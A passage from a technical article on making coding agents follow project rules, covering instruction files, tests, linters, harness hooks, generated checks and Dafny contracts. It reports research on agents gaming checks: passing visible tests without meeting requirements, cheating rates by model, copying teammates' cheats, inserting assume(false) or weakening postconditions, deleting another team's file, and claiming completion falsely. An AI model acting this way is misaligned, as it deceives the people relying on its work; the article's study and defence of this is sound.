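Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found savings in time and tokens across more projects. They had Codex recreate 124 small changes from 10 repositories with and without an AGENTS.md file. With it, the median running time fell by 28.6%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median number of output tokens by 16.6%. They didn't test whether the code was correct, so some of the faster runs may have produced worse code.

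Gloaguen and colleagues measured higher costs, although both studies used versions of GPT-5.2 in Codex. The results may still be compatible, because output tokens are only part of the cost. Median total tokens rose by 1.3% in the study by Lulla and colleagues. They also chose small code changes and selected files that covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose. A file may save time on such tasks and still prompt extra testing and reading on larger ones.

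### Why success and compliance can move in opposite directions

In these studies, a task succeeds if the agent's code passes a set of tests. The tests usually check what the program does, so they can't detect whether the agent used uv or avoided editing a protected file. A rule can therefore do what the team wanted without improving the success rate.

It can even lower the success rate, because some rules forbid the easiest way to pass the tests. Suppose a team runs an agent 100 times on the failing solver test, with and without the sparse-matrix rule (the numbers are invented):

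| What the agent does | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a dense branch, and the test passes | 60 | 5 |
| Fixes the calling code, and the test passes | 30 | 75 |
| Leaves the solver alone, and the test still fails | 10 | 20 |
| **Task success** | **90%** | **80%** |
| **Compliance** | **40%** | **95%** |
| **Both** | **30%** | **75%** |

The rule lowers task success by 10 points but more than doubles the number of changes the team can use. If the team looked only at task success, it would delete the rule. The share of runs that both complete the task and follow the rule is a better basis for deciding whether to keep it.

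A single run per task is a poor basis for that decision. *Cortex* (2026) cites repeated trials in which one run of a task reliably tracked the agent's overall score for fewer than one task in five. The system it describes runs each task several times with the current instructions and several times with a proposed change, then compares the results task by task. Khatri calculated that adding tasks improves such a comparison more than adding repeats. Few teams can test every line this way, so it makes sense to reserve the method for rules that take a lot of work to follow.

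### Permanent and temporary specifications

Developers disagree about whether to keep a written specification of the whole program, not just individual rules. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) argues that they should treat the specification as the lasting source and the code as disposable. He gave Claude Code a 926-word specification of a simple coding agent, and it wrote a working one. He then gave that agent the same specification, and it wrote another working version of itself. He concludes that reviewers should examine the specification instead of every line of generated code.

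The demonstration covers a small program of a familiar kind, and Monperrus checked the results by hand. He acknowledges that longer specifications are harder to verify and may contradict themselves. As a larger example, he cites Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, whose agents wrote about a million lines of code. That team treated its documents as the main record of the project, but Lopopolo doesn't report regenerating the code from them. He says the team continually repaired the existing code, which at first took up every Friday.

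Eisele takes the opposite view in *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy*. He proposes a short "change brief" that covers only the next change: the intended outcome, the open questions, the affected parts of the system, any new constraints, and how to check the result. Once the change ships, the team would discard most of the brief. They would move lasting facts into tests, database rules, access policies and similar artifacts, and keep prose only for reasons that fit nowhere else.

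His main argument is that users depend on what the program actually does. If a program has rounded a figure wrongly for three years, other systems may rely on the error, even though no specification mentions it. A program regenerated from the specification could break those systems. Monperrus could answer that the team should add the behaviour to the specification, but someone has to discover it first. Eisele's approach has a weakness too, because a team in a hurry may discard the brief before moving its lasting constraints elsewhere.

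*Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)* (Zhang and Xia, 2026) describes a compromise from the authors' work at Thoughtworks, a software consultancy. The team keeps a detailed prompt beside the code in version control. Developers edit the prompt first when they want to change what the program does, and then have the model update the code. They edit the code first when they want to tidy it without changing its behaviour, and then update the prompt. Zhang and Xia recommend the method for regulated or long-lived systems, but not for urgent repairs, experiments or one-off scripts. The method needs experienced developers at the start, and Zhang and Xia admit that two people may write different specifications from the same requirement.

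No published experiment seems to have compared the three approaches on the same project. The studies of instruction files partly support Eisele's case against permanent descriptions, since agents gained little from repository overviews and readily followed outdated conventions. The studies give less reason to discard constraints, which an agent often can't infer from the code. All three approaches would keep the sparse-matrix rule after the change that prompted it was finished. Eisele would turn it into a test and keep one line of prose for the memory figure.

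## Turning requirements into tests and automatic checks

A test for the sparse-matrix rule works the same way in the fourth hour of a session as in the first minute, because it runs outside the model and checks only the code. Its result doesn't depend on how much text the model has read or what the last summary left out. In McMillan's experiment, for example, the program that looked for the tracking comment checked an agent's twentieth function by the same standard as its first.

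An automatic check gives the agent a chance to repair violations, though it doesn't make them less frequent. An agent that follows a rule on 98% of edits has a 36% chance of making fifty edits without a violation. If a check catches 90% of violations and the agent correctly repairs the ones caught, the chance that an edit leaves a violation behind falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance that no violations remain after fifty edits rises to 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%. The check also reduces the effect of a decline in compliance during the session, but doesn't remove it. If compliance drops to 80% late in the session, 2% of edits will leave a violation behind with the check, compared with 20% without it.

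This calculation assumes that checks miss violations at random. Real checks miss the same kinds of violation every time, so it matters which kinds each check can detect.

It also matters whether a check can stop the agent's work. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work continues, from a gate, which blocks the next step. Jarmak points out that a warning in a prompt doesn't remove any of the agent's capabilities. A team also can't rely on the agent's own report that it has finished. In one set of runs that Jarmak cites, a model submitted work every time, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks.

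Someone also has to confirm that the check ran on the final version of the code. In the experiments by Mehtiyev and colleagues, an outdated test command ran no tests and the system still reported success. A team can avoid this by rerunning the checks on the finished commit, from a copy that the agent can't edit.

### What each kind of check can detect

| Check | What it examines | A violation it catches | A violation it misses |
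|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The program's behaviour on chosen inputs | A solver accepts a dense matrix | A dense branch that no test reaches |
| Linter rule | The structure of the source code | A solver file calls `toarray()` | A solver makes a dense matrix some other way |
| Import-graph check | Which files import which others | A solver imports a module of dense-matrix helpers | The agent pastes a helper's code into the solver |
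| Command filter | Commands and their arguments | The agent installs a banned package | The agent copies the package's code into the project |
| Harness hook | The agent's tool calls | The agent edits a protected test file | The agent changes the file through a tool the hook doesn't cover |

A test of the solver's precondition takes only a few lines. In this one, `SOLVERS` is a dictionary of all the solver functions, and `np.eye(4)` creates a dense 4-by-4 matrix:

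```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("solve", SOLVERS.values())
def test_solver_rejects_dense_matrix(solve):
    with pytest.raises(TypeError):
        solve(np.eye(4), np.ones(4))
```

If an agent adds a branch for dense matrices, this test fails immediately. But it still passes if the solver rejects dense input and converts sparse input to dense form internally. Other small tests won't catch this either, because the solver still returns the right answer.

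A memory test would catch that case. It could give each solver a sparse system with 20,000 unknowns and fail if the solver allocates more than 100 MB. A dense copy would need 3.2 GB, so the test would fail however the agent had written the conversion. But the test covers only the code that runs. If the solver makes a dense copy only when it fails to converge, a system that converges won't expose it.

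A linter is a program that inspects source code without running it. Many linters work on the syntax tree, a representation of the code as nested parts such as functions, calls and names. This rule looks for SciPy's two conversion functions in every solver file:

```python
import ast, pathlib, sys

found = False
for path in pathlib.Path("solvers").rglob("*.py"):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(path.read_text())):
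        if isinstance(node, ast.Attribute) and node.attr in {"toarray", "todense"}:
            print(f"{path}:{node.lineno}: dense conversion")
            found = True
sys.exit(1 if found else 0)
```

The rule examines the syntax tree, so it ignores comments that mention `toarray()` and covers branches that no test runs. However, it misses `A @ np.eye(A.shape[0])`, which multiplies a sparse matrix by a dense identity matrix and returns a dense copy without using either name. It also flags harmless conversions, such as that of a single sparse column with a million entries, which takes only 8 MB, because it can't distinguish a column from a full matrix.

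The agent could also put the conversion in a helper function outside the `solvers` folder. An import-graph check can forbid solver files from importing the helper's module. The check follows imports from file to file, so it can also detect an indirect import through a third file, which a reviewer looking at one changed file would easily miss.

Command filters and hooks can enforce rules about the agent's actions. For a rule such as "ask before adding a dependency", a hook can block the installation until a person approves it. Hooks are also convenient for running the other checks. For example, a hook can run the linter after each edit and report any violation to the agent before it writes more code that depends on the mistake.

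### How ContextCov generates checks

Writing a check for every line of an instruction file takes time. *ContextCov* describes a system in which models write the checks from the file in four steps.

The system first splits the instruction file into individual rules and keeps the headings above each one. A line such as "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests, so a model rewrites it as a complete sentence that includes that scope. Without this step, the check might also flag user interface tests that don't use pytest.

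A model then assigns each rule to one of four groups. The table shows an example of each from the instruction file of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, together with the number of checks that ContextCov generated for the 12 projects in its main experiment:

| Group | Example rule | Form of check | Checks generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Never run `npm run compile` | Command filter | 296 |
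| Source | Leave out unnecessary parentheses around a function's parameter | Syntax-tree rule | 241 |
| Architecture, mechanical | Put code under `workbench` in one of four subfolders | File-path or import-graph check | 158 |
| Architecture, by meaning | Don't use another component's storage keys | Judgement by an AI model | 93 |

In the third step, Claude Code writes a Python check for each rule in the first three groups. It tries the check on the project and revises it if the results look like false alarms. The system rejects checks that have syntax errors or fail a trial run. Developers can read, change or switch off the accepted checks, and when a check looks wrong, they often find that the original rule was vague.

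In the last step, the system enforces the rules. It filters commands by putting stand-ins for programs such as `npm` where the shell looks first. A stand-in either passes the command on to the real program or refuses it and prints the rule. An agent could get around this by giving the program's full path. *ContextCov* presents the filter as protection against a well-meaning agent's mistakes, not against an attacker. For rules in the fourth group, an AI model reviews the change and issues a warning but doesn't block anything.

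### What the checks achieved

The experiment used 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects. An agent running GPT-5.2 did each task three ways: with only the text of an AGENTS.md file, with comments from an AI reviewer (Claude Opus 4.5), and with the generated checks. The reviewer and the checks could each send the agent back to correct its work up to five times.

| | Text only | AI reviewer | Generated checks |
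|---|---|---|---|
| Final patches free of violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Average violations per patch | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Solved and free of violations | 36.7% | 28.3% | 52.0% |
| Average rounds of feedback | None | 2.85 | 1.67 |
| Average time per task | 328 s | 461 s | 422 s |

The fourth row, calculated from the published counts, best shows how much of the work a team could use. Compared with text alone, the checks raised that share by about 15 percentage points and added about a minute and a half per task.

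The compliance figures are biased in favour of the checks, because the same checks gave the agent feedback and scored the final patches. An agent that can keep correcting its work until a check passes will do well on that check. A patch scored as "free of violations" could still contain violations that the checks can't detect, and the experiment didn't measure how many of these there were.

A second measurement suggests that the improvement may not extend much beyond the generated checks. When the AI reviewer judged the final patches, it found no faults in 30.1% of those made with the checks and 29.2% of those made with text alone. The reviewer may have faulted patches for matters unrelated to the rules, as *ContextCov* suggests. Still, this was the only comparison that didn't use the generated checks to judge compliance, and it showed almost no difference.

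Some flagged violations weren't real either. The researchers ran the checks on the projects' existing code, which produced 5,435 flags, and people examined a sample of 384. They confirmed 82.8% as real violations, so about one in six was a false alarm. If the rate was similar for the agents' patches, some patches counted as violations in the table broke no rule, and the agents spent some feedback rounds changing code that was already acceptable.

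The increase in solved tasks is a more independent result, because the projects' own tests measured it. With the checks, the agent solved 22 tasks that it had failed with text alone and failed 9 that it had solved. This difference has a p-value of 0.031, but the study didn't correct for making three such comparisons, and a standard correction would raise the p-value above the usual significance threshold. The data are therefore good evidence that the checks didn't reduce overall success, but weaker evidence that they increased it.

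The checks may still harm particular projects, even if the average doesn't show it. In Pylint, which had the most checks (135), the number of solved tasks fell from three out of six to none. Six tasks are too few for a conclusion, but the result is a reason for teams that add many strict checks at once to watch for a similar drop.

The choice of rules may also have helped. None of the projects had an instruction file suited to the experiment, so a model wrote one for each from contributor guides, linter settings and automated build files. Linters can already check the rules in their settings. Instruction files that people write for agents probably contain more rules that are hard to check automatically.

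### AI reviewers as enforcers

In the table, the AI reviewer did worse than giving the agent no feedback, even though it can read the rule and the change together and so seems well suited to rules that a syntax-tree check can't express. *ContextCov* attributes the worse result to misleading feedback, and reports that 28% of the reviewed tasks used up all five rounds.

This comparison is doubtful because the 50.3% figure may be the AI reviewer's verdict, reported a second time as the result of the generated checks. In the published results, both methods found 151 of these 300 patches free of violations and an average of 1.01 violations per patch. Such an exact match is unlikely to be chance, since the two methods gave very different results for the other two sets of patches. If the figure is the reviewer's, the reviewer raised the share of patches that satisfied it from about 29% to 50%, and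 how those patches would have scored on the checks is unknown.

The other results don't depend on that figure. The agent solved no more tasks with the reviewer than with text alone, and each task took about 40% longer. An AI reviewer may be worth the time for a rule about meaning, but this experiment gives no reason to use one where a linter rule would do.

Having a model review its own work also gave inconsistent results in early experiments reported in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). Agents tried to make programs faster, and many of their changes improved the visible score without improving real performance. The researchers had the model stop at intervals and look for signs of this. On one set of tasks, two of the four review schedules reduced the share of such changes from 78.5% to about 60%, while the other two didn't help. On another set, reviewing after every improvement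 raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

People who use AI reviewers for measurement also have to correct for the reviewers' errors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a model to look for cheating in its evaluations and revised the model several times to reduce false alarms. AISI still treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases.

Jarmak advises checking each requirement with the simplest mechanism that can do the job. The linter should check the ban on `toarray()`, and a test should check the precondition. An AI reviewer could look for dense matrices that the agent has built in unusual ways and report suspected cases to a person. A false alarm would then take someone a minute to read, rather than causing the agent to rewrite working code.

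### Requirements that resist automation

Only a minority of the rules in real instruction files can become checks on the finished code. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, 44% of the instructions counted as observable, though a hand-checked sample suggested that the true share was closer to 28%. Some of the checking scripts failed or were faulty, so only about a fifth of all instructions ended up with a correct script.

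A better model could raise that share, since the study used a fairly small one, with 14 billion parameters, to write the scripts. But some rules can't be checked from the result alone, whichever model writes the script. Some of these can be checked if a program also watches the session. For example, a hook or a command log can confirm that the agent followed the rule "run the linter". But there is no way to tell from a log whether the agent "considered the effect on memory", because that rule describes a thought.

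Rules about intent are difficult for another reason. To apply Visual Studio Code's rule about storage keys, a program has to determine which component owns a key and whether the code is using it legitimately. A team can sometimes replace such a rule with a narrower, checkable one, such as a ban on importing the storage module outside one folder. The narrower rule will forbid some harmless code and allow some harmful code, so the original wording should stay in the instruction file.

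Deliberately strict checks also cause false alarms. Given the rule "Use pnpm" (a JavaScript package manager), ContextCov blocks three competing managers throughout the project, even if the rule's author had only one folder in mind. *ContextCov* justifies this strictness by arguing that a developer can correct a false alarm, whereas nobody notices a missed violation. This is reasonable for rules that protect data or security, but frequent false alarms about style will lead developers to switch the checks off.

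Checks need upkeep as well. ContextCov regenerates a check when someone edits the rule or the headings above it, but not when the code changes. If the team renames the `solvers` folder, the linter rule shown earlier finds no files, reports no violations and passes. The written rule also goes out of date, but a reader can see that it names a folder that no longer exists. One extra line can prevent the false pass by making the linter fail when it finds no files.

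### Passing the tests without meeting the requirement

A requirement usually covers all inputs, and checking them all takes a formal proof. A test checks only particular inputs, so an agent that works until the tests pass may stop before it has met the requirement. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, and warns that both human inspection and AI judges can miss it.

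Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between passing visible tests and meeting the full specification. They gave agents written specifications for 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel, along with tests of the individual features. Hidden tests then used those features in combination, as the specification required. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but in runs with Claude Code, the hidden-test scores were 43 to 48 percentage points lower.

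The gap tended to be wider for larger programs, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The gap never exceeded 21 points on programs whose reference version had under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 points on some with more than 25,000.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, although deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had built features that worked separately but failed together, such as database commands that couldn't share a table. A developer who relies on the visible tests would accept the program in either case. The models date from early 2026, and the stronger ones had smaller gaps, so current models probably do better on the same programs.

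Adding tests didn't reliably solve the problem. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the gap for one database program fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for a C compiler rose by 25 points. The gaps for several other programs hardly changed.

A thorough set of tests can still omit a whole kind of requirement, as happened with a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, and nearly all the failures occurred because it accepted invalid programs. Its developers had relied on a well-known collection of over 900 test programs, which checks that valid programs run correctly but not that invalid ones cause an error. Tests that give the solver only sparse matrices likewise can't show whether it rejects a dense one.

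For deliberate cheating, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent figures. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested 20 models on 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. These are some of the published rates:

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
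| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a news report on the tracker, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), cheating here includes misleading a test and also overstepping a boundary, as when an agent told to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

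The best models now cheat in about one run in a hundred, but rates vary so much between models that a team can't assume its own is among the best. The rate also depends on what the agent knows about the check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested six leading models in groups of agents that could see one another's submissions. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of them cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy.

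Rejecting a cheat didn't stop others from copying it. In the same experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, compared with 94% after seeing a successful one. For the sparse-matrix rule, this means that when a check rejects a dense branch, the team should remove the code from the shared record, or at least keep it away from the next agent, because a "rejected" label offers little protection.

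### What a written requirement adds for the reviewer

Suppose the solver test fails again because the calling code builds a dense matrix. The agent leaves the solver alone and changes the caller to this:

```python
solve(csr_matrix(build_dense(mesh)), b)
```

SciPy's `csr_matrix` stores a matrix in sparse form, so the solver receives the type it requires and the test passes. The linter finds neither banned name, and it doesn't inspect the calling code. But `build_dense` still creates the full matrix first, so on a real problem the program will run out of memory, as it would have with a dense branch in the solver.

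A reviewer who sees only the test results has no reason to object. The written instruction to change the caller doesn't expose the fault either, because the agent did change the caller. The reason given beside the rule, that a dense matrix needs 8 TB, makes the fault obvious. A reviewer who reads it knows to look for any place where the program holds a full matrix in memory, even if the program later converts that matrix to another type.

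A reviewer can also use the written requirement to write new tests. Zhao and colleagues could write fair hidden tests only because the specification defined how the features should work together. A reviewer can do the same on a small scale by assembling and solving a system with 20,000 unknowns and measuring the whole program's memory use, including the caller's. If the agent doesn't have that test while it works, passing it is better evidence that the code meets the requirement and not just the examples the agent was given.

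## Formal specification and proof

A memory test on a system with 20,000 unknowns can't rule out a failure on some other system. A proof can cover every system, but someone first has to state the requirement in a mathematical language. They usually do this by writing a contract in the code, made up of the preconditions, postconditions and invariants that Meyer introduced with Eiffel. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the code always satisfies the contract.

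### From contract to proof

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Its guide explains that a contract is better than a comment because nobody can tell from a comment whether the code has the property it describes, and someone may later change the code without updating the comment.

The following method divides the rows of a matrix between two processors. `requires` introduces the precondition and `ensures` the postcondition:

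```dafny
method FirstShare(rows: int) returns (h: int)
  requires rows >= 2
  ensures 0 < h < rows
{
  h := rows / 2;
}
```

The verifier doesn't run this method. It works backwards from the postcondition to the weakest precondition, which is the least that must be true beforehand for the postcondition to hold afterwards. *Lecture 25*, a set of course notes on automated verification, shows how to do this by substitution. Here the method sets `h` to `rows / 2`, so putting `rows / 2` in place of `h` gives 0 < rows / 2 < rows. The stated precondition has to guarantee this, so the statement to prove is

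rows ≥ 2 ⇒ 0 < rows / 2 < rows,

where ⇒ means "implies" and the division rounds down. The verifier passes this statement to a solver, which searches for a number of rows that makes it false. No such number exists, so the method is correct for every matrix with at least two rows. If someone relaxes the precondition to `rows >= 1`, the solver finds a counterexample: with one row, `h` is 0. Tests with 2, 10 and 1,000 rows would still pass.

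Loops need more help, because the verifier can't know how many times a loop will run. *Setup & Installation*, a page from a Dafny course, defines a loop invariant as a property that holds before the loop starts and after every pass, and that implies the postcondition once the loop ends. The next method counts the numbers needed to store half of a symmetric matrix, including the diagonal:

```dafny
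method HalfSize(n: nat) returns (total: nat)
  ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  total := 0;
  var row := 0;
  while row < n
    invariant row <= n
    invariant total == row * (row + 1) / 2
  {
    row := row + 1;
    total := total + row;
  }
}
```

Before the loop, `row` and `total` are both 0, so the invariants hold. Each pass adds row + 1 to the total. If the invariants hold before a pass, the new total is row(row + 1)/2 + (row + 1), which equals (row + 1)(row + 2)/2, the same formula for the next row. When the loop ends, `row` equals `n`, and the second invariant becomes the postcondition. Without the invariants, the verifier would reject this program even though it is correct.

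When one method calls another, Dafny verifies the caller using only the called method's contract, not its body, as the course slides *Software Specification* explain. This lets the verifier check a large program one method at a time, but a caller's proof can't use anything the contract leaves out.

### The sparse-matrix rule as a contract

In Dafny, a programmer could define a matrix as either sparse or dense and write the rule as a precondition:

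```dafny
datatype Matrix =
  | Sparse(rows: nat, cols: nat, entries: map<(nat, nat), real>)
  | Dense(rows: nat, cols: nat, values: seq<seq<real>>)

method Solve(A: Matrix, b: seq<real>) returns (x: seq<real>)
  requires A.Sparse?
  requires A.rows == A.cols == |b|
  ensures Solves(A, x, b)
```

`Solves` stands for a definition, not shown here, of what counts as a solution. If the calling code passes a dense matrix, the verifier reports an error at the call, before anyone runs the program. In the failure from *Human Spec*, that error would have directed Claude to the code that needed fixing.

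The part of the rule about memory is much harder to express, because preconditions and postconditions describe values when a method starts and ends. A solver that fills an 8 TB array can return the same `x` as one that doesn't, so both satisfy the contract. A team could track allocations with a counter that exists only in the proof, and require that the solver allocate no more than, say, 20 numbers for each stored coefficient. Every function that allocates memory would then have to update the counter, and the team would have to trust the allocation figures for any outside library.

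The need for a proof may even push an agent towards the dense version, if that version is easier to prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) had agents write both the code and the proofs for whole software projects. In five runs, the agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The agents proved all 250 specifications in these runs, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code.

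Rounding is another difficulty because Dafny's `real` numbers are exact, while a practical solver uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) makes a similar simplification when translating Rust programs into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Its proofs therefore apply to an idealised calculation and don't show how much error the actual program accumulates.

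A proof covers more inputs than a test but may cover less of the requirement. If the solver makes a dense copy internally, the memory test in the previous section would catch it on the system the test runs, but a proof of the contract above wouldn't catch it on any system. The prose rule covers both the input type and the memory but doesn't guarantee that the code will follow either part.

### How well models write verified code

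Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) provide a baseline in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They gave nine models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. Each model usually had five attempts and received the verifier's error messages between attempts. The tasks were in Dafny, Lean, and Rust (with the Verus verifier), and were typically solvable in under 100 lines.

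| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Rust with Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The study's headline figures are in the last column, and a developer using one model wouldn't reach them. Dafny was easiest partly because its solver finds much of the proof automatically, whereas in Lean the model has to choose the proof steps. Adding a plain-language description to the formal specification made no significant difference on the tasks where Bursuc and colleagues tried it.

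Models have improved quickly at the easier job of proving existing programs correct. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs that lack the annotations needed for a proof, the best success rate in June 2024 was 68%. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89% in 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 92.7% with *AxDafny* (2026), which has the model repeatedly revise its work. But AxDafny verified only 28.0% of a set of hard competition problems.

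Li and Wang's results from November 2026 show that models are improving fast and differ widely. They wrote specifications for 159 Rust programs, translated the programs mechanically into Lean, and gave most agents 100 tool calls to prove each specification. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% of the specifications, the older Claude Opus 4.5 proved 3.8%, and the second-best agent proved 18.9%. On the 20 matrix programs, which are closest to the solver, Opus 5.5 proved 12 and the other seven agents proved none.

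Whole projects are still harder to verify than single programs. The best agent tested by Ye and colleagues, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 of 43 projects. The unproved specifications often depended on facts about the whole program, which the agent had to discover and prove first. Each run lasted at most 90 minutes, and newer models would probably do better.

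The large machine-checked proofs of autumn 2026 also suggest that such proofs now take much less time to write. Dozens of agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, and one of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days, according to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*.

An agent that can't find a proof may try to get around the verifier by adding the line `assume(false)`, from which anything follows, or by changing the postcondition to `true`. Bursuc and colleagues had to block both. In Ye and colleagues' main test, the grader rejected a submitted proof as cheating for 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unproved. A contract therefore needs the same protection as a HUMAN spec block or a test file.

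### Whether the contract states what the person meant

No program can satisfy the contract for `Solve`, although it looks reasonable. The postcondition requires a solution for every square sparse matrix, but some square matrices have none for a given `b`. The comment-only contract shown earlier for the same function has the same fault, but a human reader would probably fill in the missing exception without noticing.

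An easy repair is to let the solver report whether it succeeded:

```dafny
method Solve(A: Matrix, b: seq<real>) returns (solved: bool, x: seq<real>)
  requires A.Sparse? && A.rows == A.cols == |b|
  ensures solved ==> Solves(A, x, b)
```

The contract is now too weak, because a solver that always returns `false` satisfies it and the verifier will accept it as correct.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines these faults precisely. Let R_I be the set of input–output pairs that the person would accept, and R_F the set that the formal specification accepts. The specification is faithful if R_F = R_I. If R_F contains a pair that R_I doesn't, the specification is too weak for that input, and the verifier may approve a wrong program. If R_F lacks a pair that R_I contains, the specification is too strong for that input, and a correct program may fail.

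Six models were given 581 competition problems to translate from English into formal specifications. Nobody can list every pair in R_I, so each specification was compiled into a program and run on known examples, including inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a specification that passed every check for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three models with publicly available weights succeeded on 21.5 to 25.5%, and they often failed because their specifications didn't compile. The typical faults were leaving out an assumption about the input, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones.

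Writing the specification can be harder than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could solve, in Python, 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification. Models also review specifications unreliably. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own faulty specifications, it approved 49 of 191.

Competition problems come with careful descriptions, which ordinary software often lacks. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tested model-written postconditions for 420 Python and Java methods from real projects. A set of postconditions counted as correct if the original method satisfied it in every test, and as complete if it also rejected every one of about 24 deliberately faulty versions. GPT-5's postconditions were correct 48% of the time and complete 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's were correct more often (63%) but complete less often (21%). The models date from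 2025, so newer ones may do better. In a sample of 50 faulty versions that correct postconditions failed to reject, 78% were missed because the postconditions constrained the returned value too loosely.

In the extreme case, the specification requires almost nothing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun a 2025 method for generating verified Python code. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved only basic properties, such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. The instructions to the model included an example without a postcondition, which probably explains much of this result.

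Requiring that link helped but didn't solve the problem. Vempaty and colleagues built their own system to enforce it, and on two benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from translation or from the tests themselves. A weak specification could also cause one. In the paper's example, a method should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 still passes verification.

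Rules about an agent's conduct need a language that can describe the order of events, such as linear temporal logic. The rule "ask before adding a dependency" might become

¬install W approve,

which means that no installation happens until there is an approval. This formula is too weak as well, because one approval permits every later installation. A faithful version has to apply to each package separately. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models translated 11 of 15 requirements perfectly or nearly so, but the study recommends that a person check complex requirements that use implication. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that models write formulas with valid syntax more than 90% of the time. None of the studies reported an error rate below 10% for the meaning of the formulas in open-ended tasks.

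Written requirements sometimes leave out details needed to implement them. Ullrich, Koch and Vogelsang (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners for *From Requirements to Code*, who found their documented requirements too abstract to give to a model directly. The practitioners first broke the requirements into programming tasks and added design decisions and architectural constraints by hand. A formal specification requires at least as much detail, so a translator that receives only the original document has to guess what is missing.

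The most practical safeguard is to test the specification. A developer can take a small system with a known solution and check whether the contract would accept a wrong `x` or a solver that gives up. The second check reveals the fault in the repaired contract within a minute and requires no knowledge of proof.

### When requirements change

A verifier is useful when a requirement changes, because it finds the code that no longer fits the specification. Suppose the team allows dense matrices with up to 1,000 rows. The new precondition accepts everything the old one did, so existing calls remain valid, but the solver has to be proved correct for these dense matrices too. If the team instead tightens the precondition, the verifier reports every call that might violate it.

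The disadvantage is that proofs need repair when the code changes. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, agents sometimes rewrote code in one place and broke proofs or the build elsewhere in the project. Their benchmark starts each project from scratch, and they leave the maintenance of verified software to future work, so it is still unclear how much work it takes to keep proofs up to date over months of changes.

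Formal requirements also make some contradictions provable. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a set of specifications, which helped the researchers find several errors that human reviewers had missed. The first version of the `Solve` contract could be proved unsatisfiable in the same way.

Contracts describe what code does, so most rules about style and architecture don't belong in them. For example, adding McMillan's tracking comment to a function doesn't change its behaviour, so the function satisfies the same contract with or without it. The same is true of file locations, most naming rules and the choice of test framework. Linters and import-graph checks suit these rules better.

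### Keeping the prose and the contract together

Naumchev and Meyer (2017), in *Seamless Requirements*, proposed writing each requirement as a comment together with a small routine that a verifier can check. The customer reads the comment, and the verifier proves the routine. Their examples are in Eiffel, but they note that the method also works in Dafny. A seamless requirement for the solver could look like this:

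```dafny
// The solver finds a solution whenever the matrix is invertible.
method RequirementInvertible(A: Matrix, b: seq<real>)
  requires A.Sparse? && A.rows == A.cols == |b|
  requires Invertible(A)
{
  var solved, x := Solve(A, b);
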